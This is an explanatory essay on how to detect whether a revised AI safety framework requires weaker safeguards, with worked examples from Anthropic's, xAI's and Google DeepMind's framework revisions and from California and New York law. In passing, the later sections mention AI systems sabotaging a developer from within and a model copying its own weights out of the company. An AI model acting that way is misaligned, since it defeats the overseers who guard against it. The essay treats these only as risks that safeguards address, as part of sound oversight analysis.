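# Detecting reductions in required safeguards when the wording of an AI safety framework changes

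## Safety frameworks, the safeguards they require, and how they are revised

An AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models explains how it will handle the most serious risks those models could create, such as help with building biological weapons. The research nonprofit METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had frameworks by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

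Developers adopted these frameworks voluntarily and can rewrite them. All twelve contain some provision for updates. As an Anthropic staff member pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's policy has always included a warning that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not hold to similar ones. A new version of a framework may keep the old aims and headings but commit the company to less, to more, or to something hard to compare with the old commitment. Can a reader fairly judge which from the two texts alone?

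### From a dangerous capability to a required safeguard

Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability at which the developer considers a model too risky without extra protection. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer must have certain protections in place before going further.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, gives a clear example of a capability threshold and the safeguards it requires. A model reaches the threshold if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of any customer who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities.

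The protection against theft is a security safeguard, meant to keep anyone from stealing or leaking the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The identity check is a deployment safeguard, meant to prevent harmful use by people who have ordinary access to the model. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for a security safeguard that plants fake model weights as bait for intruders, and a deployment safeguard that uses classifiers (smaller models that scan prompts and answers in real time) to catch dangerous requests. A developer needs both kinds because a thief who has the weights can run the model without a filter, and protecting the weights doesn't stop a customer from misusing the model.

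A safety framework also specifies when safeguards must be in place. In the OpenAI framework that METR quotes, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI deploys it, while a model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A developer can therefore reduce the protection it must provide without changing the list of safeguards, by raising the capability threshold or by requiring the safeguards at a later stage.

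### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic has the longest public record of revisions. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a changelog going back to 2023, in which Anthropic lists what it changed and why. A separate web page holds the older texts and, for some of them, a redline, which is a copy of the new version with every insertion and deletion marked.

| Version | Effective date | Main change, from Anthropic's own descriptions | Redline listed? |
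|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version | Not applicable |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | New thresholds; less prescriptive safeguards | No |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two | No |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from a security standard | Yes |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Comprehensive rewrite | No |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold | Yes |
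| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Larger role for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in outside review | Yes |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Yes |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised AI research threshold; new rules on who sees full risk reports | List predates it |

Five of the nine took effect between late February and early July 2026. Version 3.4 still appears to be current in December.

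At that pace, the choice of baseline, the earlier version a revision is compared with, matters a good deal. Version 3.4 makes only a handful of adjustments to 3.3, but it is a different kind of document from 2.2, because in version 3.0 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. A series of small changes, each harmless compared with the previous version, can also add up to a large one.

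### What redlines and changelogs leave out

Redlines are good for catching small edits in important places. The best example is version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which amended a footnote about which attackers the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard had to withstand. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the amendment extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and to sophisticated insiders. Few readers would notice this change without a redline.

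A redline is nearly useless when a framework has been rewritten, because it marks nearly all the old text as deleted and nearly all the new text as inserted. The reader must still compare the two documents by hand. Anthropic's page lists no redline for versions 2.0 or 3.0 of its framework, the two revisions where a reader would most want help.

A redline of a policy also misses changes to goals kept in other documents. Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has kept many of its safety goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can change without issuing a new version of the policy. In October 2026 it removed a goal on finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) because it had met the goal early. The removal was innocent, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the old wording, but a redline of the policy would not have shown this change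 or one that made a goal easier.

Changelogs give reasons for changes, which redlines do not, but the developer chooses which changes to include. For version 2.0, Anthropic said it would describe only "the most notable changes". The entry for version 3.0, the largest revision, is two sentences long and refers readers to a separate announcement.

A changelog entry can be accurate and still mislead. In the changelog for 3.4, Anthropic wrote that the policy "now requires" it to share fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. The rest of the sentence gives the previous rule, which was to share them with all staff who hold regular clearance. Anyone who noticed only the words "now requires" would mistake this narrower circulation for a new duty. Anthropic explained that some material is sensitive enough to need tighter internal compartments, and the change might well help security.

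### Three kinds of rewording

Three kinds of edit cause most of the difficulty in judging whether a framework requires less than it did before. The example clauses below are invented.

| Kind of rewording | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The developer drops a named requirement | "We will encrypt model weights and commission an outside penetration test every year." | "We will encrypt model weights." |
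| Specific measures become an outcome | "Two employees must approve each request to access model weights, and we will log every access." | "We will protect model weights against theft by organized criminal groups." |
| A firm duty becomes discretionary | "We will suspend any account that our monitors flag for weapons-related requests." | "We will take reasonable measures, which may include suspension, against accounts that our monitors flag for weapons-related requests." |

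Removing the penetration test appears to be a clear reduction, unless the developer has moved it to another section or document. The change involving criminal groups could strengthen or weaken the safeguards, because stopping such a group might take much more than two signatures and a log, or the developer might decide that it takes less. The suspension clause still contains the word "suspension", so a search for missing safeguards would not flag it, but the developer could now comply by sending a warning email.

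A single revision can remove some commitments and make others less specific. In version 2.0 of its framework, Anthropic removed from its ASL-2 security standard a commitment to protect against two types of attack, and it replaced detailed ASL-3 safeguards with overall standards for the company to meet. It disclosed both changes in the changelog. Alongside the new version, it published planned security controls on its website under seventeen headings. These were much more detailed than most frameworks, but Anthropic labeled them non-binding.

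### What a screener decides

Nobody can give every revision of every framework a full expert review, so revisions are screened first. A person, a panel or a program compares the old and new texts, and only revisions that may have reduced a required safeguard go on to fuller review. Screening is a much narrower job than scoring a framework for overall quality.

Detecting a reduction is also separate from deciding whether it was justified. Anthropic defended the footnote in version 2.2 by arguing that the weapons threat behind the standard involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft of the weights. That may be right, but a screener should still flag the change, because the standard now covers fewer attackers, and leave Anthropic's argument to the reviewer. Screeners who weigh such arguments themselves will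 pass reductions that come with persuasive ones, and then nobody will check whether those arguments are sound.

Missing a reduction in safeguards is worse than raising a false alarm, because a false alarm wastes some of a reviewer's time, while a missed reduction may never be checked again.

### Promises and practice

A comparison of wording measures only what a developer has promised. What the developer does can be worse or better.

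In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework. It reported that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the required sixfold safety margin. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal. Version 2.0 of the framework then extended the interval to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. A screener comparing versions 1.0 and 2.0 would see clearly looser requirements, although actual practice on those points may have barely changed.

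Companies can also adopt safety measures voluntarily. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had concluded that the model fell below the threshold at which its policy would have required a comparable analysis. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on November 30, 2026, the company paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. An essay on the decision by its chief executive, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), has a section on voluntary actions. Comparing versions of a framework's text would not reveal any of these measures, or show when a company had stopped a measure it adopted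 voluntarily.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes framework promises legally binding for companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenues above $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, such a developer must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification. The full act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that breaks its own framework. This gives developers a reason to word their promises loosely or delete those they might break.

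New York has passed nearly the same rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the 30-day duty to publish and justify changes. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

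Neither state forbids a developer to weaken its framework, and neither asks for a redline or a changelog. A single justification will do. Nor did California's legislators define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, and New York's list of definitions has no entry for it. In the first instance, then, the developer decides whether its own edit counts. (Anthropic holds itself to a faster schedule, promising to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and to record the differences in the changelog.)

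Both laws could also lose force through federal action. A presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names the California and New York acts as possible prime targets. In October 2026, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discussed a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have displaced much state law.

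In Europe the relevant text is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the Code is voluntary and offers developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. METR drew mainly on this chapter for its example framework, which commits the developer to keep a changelog and to assess the framework at least once a year and whenever material changes occur. METR cautions that the example may not match the Code in full. Signatories should publish summaries of their frameworks when that is needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so the public may see little of the frameworks. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reports that the Commission's AI Office can enforce the underlying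 rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

Anthropic explains in a footnote to version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and that where laws such as SB 53 define such terms more exactly, it addresses those requirements in separate compliance frameworks. A screener who checks only the Responsible Scaling Policy could therefore be misled, because the policy that outsiders read and debate may not be the document that California can enforce.

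## What it means for one version to require less than another

To tell which of two versions requires less, it is better to compare what each would let a developer do or leave undone than to count safeguards or judge which version sounds tougher. A count won't settle the question because one demanding measure can be worth more than five trivial ones.

### What each version permits

Let C(V) be the collection of every set of safeguards that complies with version V. If a framework requires encryption of model weights and nothing else, C(V) contains encryption alone, encryption with an outside penetration test, encryption with armed guards, and so on. Each new requirement removes members from the collection, so a stricter framework has a smaller one. This gives three possible verdicts on a revision:

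- The new version is **at least as strict** if C(new) lies inside C(old), so that everything which complies now would also have complied before.
- It is **weaker** if C(old) lies strictly inside C(new), so that everything which complied before still does, and something else does too.
- The versions are **incomparable** if neither collection contains the other, so that each version permits something the other forbids.

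In the earlier example, a developer drops its yearly penetration test and keeps only encryption. The new version is weaker because any safeguards that met the old version also meet the new one, and encryption without the test now does too.

Nobody can list every member of C(V) for a real framework, but a screener rarely needs to. A screener who finds one arrangement that the new version permits and the old one forbade has shown that the new version is not at least as strict, and should send the revision to review. (Nuclear regulators ask a similar yes-or-no question about changes to a plant's plans.) To decide between "weaker" and "incomparable", the reviewer can then search for arrangements that only the old version permitted. Clearing a revision is harder, because failing to find a newly permitted arrangement doesn't prove that there isn't one.

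### Refinement in computer science

Computer scientists call this relation refinement. If a specification accepts 1, 2 or 3 as a program's answer, a revision that accepts only 1 or 2 refines it, because any program that satisfies the revision also satisfies the original. In *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics*, Meyer and Weber (2025) rebuilt the basic theory of programming from elementary set theory, with computer-checked proofs, and defined refinement using only the subset relation.

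Meyer and Weber point out that in their theory, a specification that no program could carry out may still count as a refinement. Similarly, if a new version of a framework promised something impossible, its C(V) would be empty, and an empty collection is contained in every other. Under the definition, the new version would therefore count as at least as strict as any other, even though the developer would have to break the promise or rewrite it. So a screener should also check that it is possible to comply with the new version.

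Engineers who build systems out of many parts use a fuller definition that also covers the conditions under which a promise applies. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, describe a contract as a pair made up of the components that would do the job and the environments in which they have to do it. A new contract refines an old one only if every component that satisfies the new contract also satisfies the old one, and the new contract covers every environment the old one covered.

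For a safety framework, the environments are the models and attackers within its scope. When Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from its ASL-3 security standard, the new version of the standard failed this condition, regardless of any changes to the controls. If a developer added a sixth control to its five but applied all six to only half its models, its new version would fail too. In that case, neither version refines the other.

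A variant of refinement applies to specifications that separate what a system must do from what it may do. According to *On the specification of modal systems* (2024), refining such a specification means removing some "may" steps or turning them into "must" steps. A developer that changes "will" to "may" moves in the opposite direction.

### An automatic version of the test

Cloud computing already has tools that make this comparison. An access policy sets out who can do what with which files, and a customer who edits one can easily grant more access than intended. The check described in AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* compares the edited policy with the existing one and highlights any statement that grants new access.

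In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) compare two policies by translating both into logical formulas. They use a solver to check whether the first policy allows any request that the second denies, and then check the reverse. The two results show whether the policies are the same, the first is looser, the second is looser, or they are incomparable. The solver can also count the requests that each policy allows and the other denies, which gives some idea of how far apart incomparable policies are.

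All this depends on the policies being in a formal language. Vatsa and colleagues also had a software engineer describe 47 policies in loose English, then asked GPT-4 to write a policy from each description. Most of the results were incomparable with the originals, and the researchers traced the differences to imprecise descriptions. When the engineer used a structured syntax instead, GPT-4 wrote a more precise policy in most cases. A newer model would probably do better, but no model can recover a detail that the description left out. Safety frameworks are mostly in ordinary English, so a screener is likely to find many pairs that are incomparable.

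### Five controls and a points target

The following example is invented. Five controls protect a developer's model weights, and somebody has scored each for the protection it adds:

- two-person approval of access: 30 points
- bandwidth limits, which slow any copying of data off the servers: 25 points
- hardware keys for logging in: 20 points
- monitoring of insiders: 15 points
- an outside penetration test: 10 points

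The old version requires every control except insider monitoring. The developer can comply by using the four required controls, which score 85 points, or all five, which score 100. The developer now replaces the list with a target and leaves the choice of controls open.

| Version | What complies | Points for the weakest arrangement | Verdict against the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old list | All five; all but insider monitoring | 85 | Not applicable |
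| "At least 80 points" | All five; all but insider monitoring; all but the outside test; all but hardware keys | 80 | Weaker |
| "At least 85 points" | All five; all but insider monitoring; all but the outside test | 85 | Weaker |
| "At least 90 points" | All five; all but the outside test | 90 | Incomparable |
| "At least 95 points" | All five | 100 | Stricter |

With a target of 80, both of the old arrangements still comply, and the developer can now choose to drop the outside test or the hardware keys instead. With a target of 90, the developer can drop the outside test, which the old version required, but has to monitor insiders, which used to be optional.

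The points column gives a second measure, minimum compliant protection, which is the protection provided by the weakest set of safeguards that still satisfies the text. If p(S) is the protection that a set of safeguards S provides, minimum compliant protection is the smallest value of p(S) over all S in C(V). It matters because a developer short of time or money may well do only the minimum.

The two measures can give different results. The 90-point target raises the minimum from 85 to 90, but it is incomparable with the old list. The 85-point target is weaker than the old list, although the minimum stays the same. The measures never give opposite results, because shrinking a collection can't lower its minimum. But a screener who looked only at the minimum would pass the 90-point version without noticing that the outside test had become optional. It would also be a mistake to call that version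 a reduction in protection if the scores are right.

Now suppose the new version says only "We will take reasonable measures to protect model weights". Legal interpretation aside, sensible readers could take this to require anything from 60 to 95 points. If it requires 60, twelve arrangements comply, including one with neither two-person approval nor the outside test. If it requires 95, only the full set complies, and it is worth 100. Minimum compliant protection could therefore be anywhere from 60 to 100, and the new version could be weaker, incomparable or stricter.

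The text in this case does not support any verdict, and the screener should say so. "Incomparable" is a definite finding about two known collections, so it would be the wrong word here, where nobody knows what the new collection contains.

### Verdicts over several revisions

Kastenbaum and colleagues proved that refinement is transitive, so if each version of a framework is at least as strict as the one before it, the last is at least as strict as the first.

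Two versions can each be incomparable with a third and still be comparable with each other. Suppose the developer moves from the old list to the 90-point target, and later to a version that requires two-person approval, bandwidth limits, the outside test, and either hardware keys or insider monitoring. Each version is incomparable with the one before. But the last version is weaker than the original list, because both of the old arrangements comply with it, and so does one without hardware keys. A screener who compared only consecutive versions would not find a clear reduction.

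### What the points hide

Real controls don't add up like this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule that, if layers of defence fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of the chances that it gets past each. Two independent filters that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred, but if both miss the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same independence condition to combining AI safety techniques. The scoring is also hard to fix. According to *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016), a weighted sum can work if only the average matters, but otherwise combining several measures requires accounting for the dependence between them.

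Attackers also choose their route. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, give the example of an intruder who must pass a turnstile and then a locked door to enter an office. Distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30 and following an employee through the door costs $80, for a total of $110. But a forged badge opens both and costs $100, so the cheapest attack costs $100.

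A points score could mislead badly, because a control's worth depends on which others are in place. If the company hires a better guard, who costs $60 to distract, the intruder forges the badge and the cheapest attack still costs $100. If the company removes the guard altogether, the cost of the cheapest attack falls by $20 to $80, even though the guard seemed to be worth $30.

It also depends on who is attacking. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US research organization, sorted attackers into five levels of capability and described benchmark security measures for each of five security levels. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the scheme to the techniques behind AI models in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Both reports describe what it would take to secure a particular asset against an adversary of a particular capability, rather than scoring a company's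 overall security.

In the five-control example, replacing the outside test with insider monitoring would probably help against a dishonest employee but could easily hurt against a criminal group looking for an unpatched server. Whether the 90-point version raises or lowers the minimum therefore depends on the attacker, and a single score can't show this.

These problems affect the set comparison much less. If C(new) lies inside C(old), everything the developer may do now was already allowed, so the minimum level of protection can't fall, whatever the scoring method or attacker. The set comparison has the same problems only when the text states its requirement as a level of protection, because then someone has to measure protection to know what complies.

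### Strictness, specificity and verifiability

A clause can get worse in three ways that readers often confuse. **Strictness** is how much the clause requires, **specificity** is how exactly it describes what the developer will do, and **verifiability** is whether an outsider can tell if the developer did it. The clauses below are invented, and each revision changes the original clause, not the previous revision.

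| Clause | What it loses |
|---|---|
| Original: "Two employees must approve each request to read, copy or move model weights, and we will publish an outside auditor's report on this every year." | Not applicable |
| "One employee must approve each request to read, copy or move model weights, and we will publish an outside auditor's report on this every year." | Strictness |
| "Two employees must approve all access to model weights, and we will publish an outside auditor's report on this every year." | Specificity |
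| "Two employees must approve each request to read, copy or move model weights, and an outside auditor will report on this to our board every year." | Verifiability |

The one-employee version is as exact and as easy to check as the original but requires less. "All access" is vaguer than "read, copy or move" but covers at least as much. In the version with the private report, the same two people still approve each request and an auditor still checks, but the public has to rely on the company's account.

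In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs during the work. The paper reports that xAI's February 2025 version committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards. By August, xAI said only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. In February it had also committed to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. Both changes make the framework less strict, because xAI could now comply without arranging outside testing or notifying law enforcement.

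Google DeepMind's changes are harder to classify. Version 2.0 of its framework set a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 changed the threshold to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The new wording is less specific and harder for an outsider to check, but it may not be less strict. The safeguards will apply sooner than before if Google DeepMind treats a 50 percent speedup as substantial, and later if it waits for a tripling.

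The same revision replaced a list of things that monitoring should draw on, such as misuse incidents and continued testing, with just the phrase "post-market monitoring". Here the less specific wording is probably also less strict, since less thorough monitoring would now comply. Deleting detail often has this effect because detail usually rules something out, so a screener should check what the deleted detail ruled out.

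Stelling and colleagues lowered the companies' scores for all of these changes. That makes sense for a study of whether outsiders can hold developers to account, but a screener can't tell from a lower score whether the developer now has to do less.

### Should lost verifiability count as a reduction?

There is a case for counting a change as a reduction if it makes a promise harder for outsiders to check, because a promise that nobody can check puts little pressure on a company under commercial strain. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a public document describing a model and its testing, although its framework committed it to share evaluation results. Outsiders could notice the omission because xAI had promised to publish something, but they wouldn't have known if it had promised only to file the results internally. Unverifiable promises are also harder to enforce, since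 California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework only if someone finds out. Stelling and colleagues observe that, without independent audits, an outsider can't tell a company with good practices and sparse documentation from one with strong promises and poor follow-through.

The argument against counting every loss of verifiability as a reduction is that openness can weaken security. According to RAND, AI companies hold a good deal of security information that they can't responsibly share with outsiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization, or limiting how much any one person or system can see, the central principle for protecting AI techniques, and they make it stricter at each higher level of security. A company that follows this advice will become harder to inspect as its security improves. Treating that change as a reduction would penalize the company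 for improving and give reviewers many false alarms. An auditor with inside access can also hold a company accountable by checking what it does, even if its published promises are vague.

The case against calling the new version "weaker" is stronger. If the same arrangements for protecting the weights comply before and after the change, the developer has to protect them just as well, so a screener would be wrong to report a reduction. But compliance is harder to verify, and a reviewer should know that, so the screener should flag the change under a separate label, such as "less verifiable".

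However, an outside check can itself be a safeguard. A penetration test finds holes that the developer then fixes, whether or not anybody publishes the results. If the developer stops promising the test, the set comparison already detects the change, because an arrangement without the test now complies. If the developer keeps the test but stops publishing the report, only the verifiability label applies.

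## Matching old clauses to new ones and finding what has gone

Before a screener can tell whether a new version permits more than the old one, someone has to work out which parts of the new text replaced which parts of the old. This takes minutes after a light edit, but it can be the hardest part of the job after a rewrite. If the clauses are matched wrongly, the verdict will be wrong however carefully the screener compares them.

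### Breaking a clause into fields

It helps to record each safeguard on a form with nine fields. The table shows the form filled in for the ASL-3 Security Standard in version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy.

| Field | ASL-3 Security Standard, version 2.1 | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Anthropic; its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether it has met the standard | Section 4.3 |
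| How firmly | "Will need to satisfy" the listed criteria | Section 4.2 |
| What measure | Controls that leave Anthropic "highly protected" against most attempts at theft, including controls on insiders | Section 4.2, footnote 11 |
| Which models or assets | Weights of models that need the standard, including copies held by outside partners | Section 4.2 |
| Which attackers | Hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that use untargeted techniques | Section 4.2 |
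| What trigger | Anthropic can't show that a model is safely below a weapons or AI research threshold | Sections 2 and 3.3 |
| By when | Before it deploys or trains models above the threshold, unless interim measures give the same assurance | Sections 4.3 and 6.2 |
| What proof | An internal Safeguards Report, and fresh approval at least once a year | Section 4.3 |
| What exceptions | State programs that target Anthropic specifically; about ten non-state groups with state-level resources; some insiders | Section 4.2, footnote 11 |

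The policy sets out this duty in several places. One sentence sets the standard, which is protection against most attackers, while the trigger, the deadline and the exceptions appear elsewhere, partly in a footnote. That sentence is identical in version 2.2, so a screener who compared only that sentence across the two versions could miss that the duty had shrunk.

The firmness field needs particular care because a firm criterion can contain softer parts. Anthropic wrote that it "will need to satisfy" a criterion on access controls, and that it expected this to include physical security, encryption and several other measures. Encryption is therefore expected but not strictly required. A screener who entered it as a firm duty would wrongly report a lost requirement if a later version left it out.

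A screener can't assume that new text means new duties, because filling an empty field can make a clause either stricter or looser. A clause with no deadline leaves the timing to the developer, so adding one makes the clause stricter. But adding an exception to a clause that had none makes it looser, because the clause previously covered everything.

### Pairing the clauses

The search should run from the old version to the new one, because a deleted requirement leaves nothing in the new text to start from. For each old duty, the screener looks through the whole new version, and any document it refers to, for clauses that name the same measure or protect the same asset, whatever their heading or position. The screener keeps every plausible candidate and checks each one field by field. The old duty has survived only if the candidates together cover all of it.

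When a developer splits a clause, a screener needs to compare the old clause with all the new passages together. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published in December, listed filters for questions about "weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism". The matching item in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), published in June, covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. A screener who compared only these two items would report that xAI had dropped its filters against cyberattacks. But in a separate passage on cyber misuse, xAI wrote that it also secures its systems with "moderation filters" and monitoring. Together, the two new passages cover roughly the same subjects as the old item, though in vaguer terms.

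Merged clauses cause the opposite problem. Suppose a developer had promised to log every access to model weights and, separately, to review the access logs for its training code every week. It now promises to "log and regularly review access to model weights and training code". The new clause strengthens the promise about weights, because somebody will now review those logs, but it weakens the promise about training code, because "regularly" could mean once a year. The screener has to compare a merged clause separately with each old clause it replaces.

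Headings are little help in matching clauses after a rewrite. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had separate headings for the ASL-3 Deployment and Security Standards in a chapter on assessing safeguards. The main chapters of version 3.4 cover industry-wide recommendations, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports and governance, and ASLs appear in the table of contents only in the title of an appendix.

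### Why a redline can't do the pairing

A program that makes redlines typically looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, and marks everything else as deleted or inserted. Take these two invented sentences:

- Old: "Two employees must approve each copy of the weights."
- New: "Each copy of the weights needs approval from two employees."

"Two employees must approve each copy of the weights" and "Each copy of the weights needs approval from two employees" require the same thing. A text-comparison program matches "each copy of the weights", marks "two employees must approve" as deleted, and marks "needs approval from two employees" as new. It can't also match "two employees" because the two phrases have changed places. Similarly, when a developer moves a whole section, an unchanged paragraph appears once as a deletion and again as an insertion. Common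 words such as "we will" and "the model" also match by accident, so unrelated sentences look like edits of each other.

Software that compares meaning is better at finding candidates. One common method converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists, and then pairs the closest. It would probably pair the two sentences above, but it would also tend to pair "we will commission an outside test" with "we may commission an outside test", and give them a high score. Two clauses about similar things are worth comparing, but their similarity is not evidence that they require the same thing, so a person or a language model still has to go through the fields.

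### How a named requirement disappears

When an old clause has no full match, the screener should find out what happened to it. There are five main possibilities, and different evidence confirms each.

| What happened | What the new text contains | Evidence that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer deleted it | Nothing on the measure, or a mention for some other purpose | A search of the whole framework and its linked documents finds no such duty |
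| A general phrase absorbed it | Wording broad enough to include the measure | The developer could satisfy the phrase without the measure |
| The developer moved it | A reference to another document | The other document exists, contains the measure and binds the developer |
| It became a recommendation or goal | The same measure with "aim", "expect" or "recommend" | The developer could fall short without breaking the framework |
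| A changed definition emptied it | The same clause, possibly word for word | Some person, model or attack fits the old definition but not the new one |

According to its changelog, Anthropic deleted a commitment in version 2.1 of its framework to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. The company said that keeping the commitment would add needless complexity, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. A screener should check a substitute like this in the same way as any other possible match, because a developer can call one promise a replacement for another even if the two don't require the same things.

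In version 2.0, Anthropic absorbed a specific requirement into a general one. The old policy set aside 1 percent of compute for drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. The new policy requires Anthropic to match the efforts of likely adversaries, which could take more or less than 1 percent, depending on what Anthropic thinks adversaries will spend.

A move can conceal a demotion. A reader looking for a rule that several people must authorize access to model weights could find one among the planned controls that Anthropic published in 2024, but those were non-binding. (Nuclear regulators have rules about text that plant operators move to lower-level documents.)

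The clearest case of a requirement becoming a goal involves models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. Under version 1.0, a model that reached this threshold would have automatically triggered stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 made the threshold a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, and by version 2.2 Anthropic promised only to "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 Security Standard when a model reached it. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered called for ASL-3. Version 3.0 went further, turning some of the company's own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

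Changes of vocabulary are the easiest to miss. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on version 2.0, points out that the old policy covered "containment" and the new one only "security". The commentary explains that containment also included the risk that a model might copy its own weights out of the company, though it concedes that this hardly applied at ASL-3. A screener who treated the two words as synonyms would have lost that risk from the attacker field.

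### The insider footnote

The table compares the old and new wording of the footnote that Anthropic amended in version 2.2 of its policy.

| Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Controls to mitigate "most insider risk" | Controls to mitigate "basic insider risk" | The promise covers fewer insiders |
| Excludes "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" | Either description is now enough |
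| No definition of a sophisticated insider | One who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to systems that process weights | Access decides, not skill |
| Further improvements during "ASL-4 preparations" | Further improvements during "preparations for higher security levels" | No named milestone |

In a redline, the main change to the exclusion is that "highly" is deleted and "or" is added. An insider used to fall outside the standard only if they were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. Under the new wording, an ordinary researcher acting alone falls outside it if they can request temporary access to the right machines.

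The rest of the standard is the same in both versions. "Internal employees" is still on the list of attackers that Anthropic promises to resist, so a screener who checked only the list would miss the change. The new footnote is longer and more specific than the old one, but it requires less. Controls that do nothing to stop theft by employees with access now appear to comply, and it is hard to think of insider controls that would satisfy the old footnote but not the new one. The new version is therefore weaker under the set comparison.

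The definitions also overlap. Anthropic defined a basic insider as someone without access to those systems, and a sophisticated insider as someone who has access or can request it. An employee who could request access but hasn't fits both definitions. Read literally, the footnote both includes and excludes protection against that employee.

Anthropic called the change "a minor revision". It argued in the changelog that relatively few employees would be capable of stealing a model, so leaving them out hardly affected the risk. It also said that the main danger at the AI research threshold was AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't depend on anyone stealing weights.

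Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the change was small. Anthropic hadn't said how many employees could access systems that process model weights, or explained what counted as such a system. Greenblatt guessed that this group included anyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, which could be a large share of the technical staff.

Greenblatt also argued that the exclusion could weaken protection against attackers who were still covered. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that isn't secure against its own employees may not be secure against these groups either. Anthropic left the wording of its promise about organized cybercrime unchanged, but removed some of the pressure to build controls that would help it keep that promise. This is a good reason to compare the whole standard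 again after a change to one exception.

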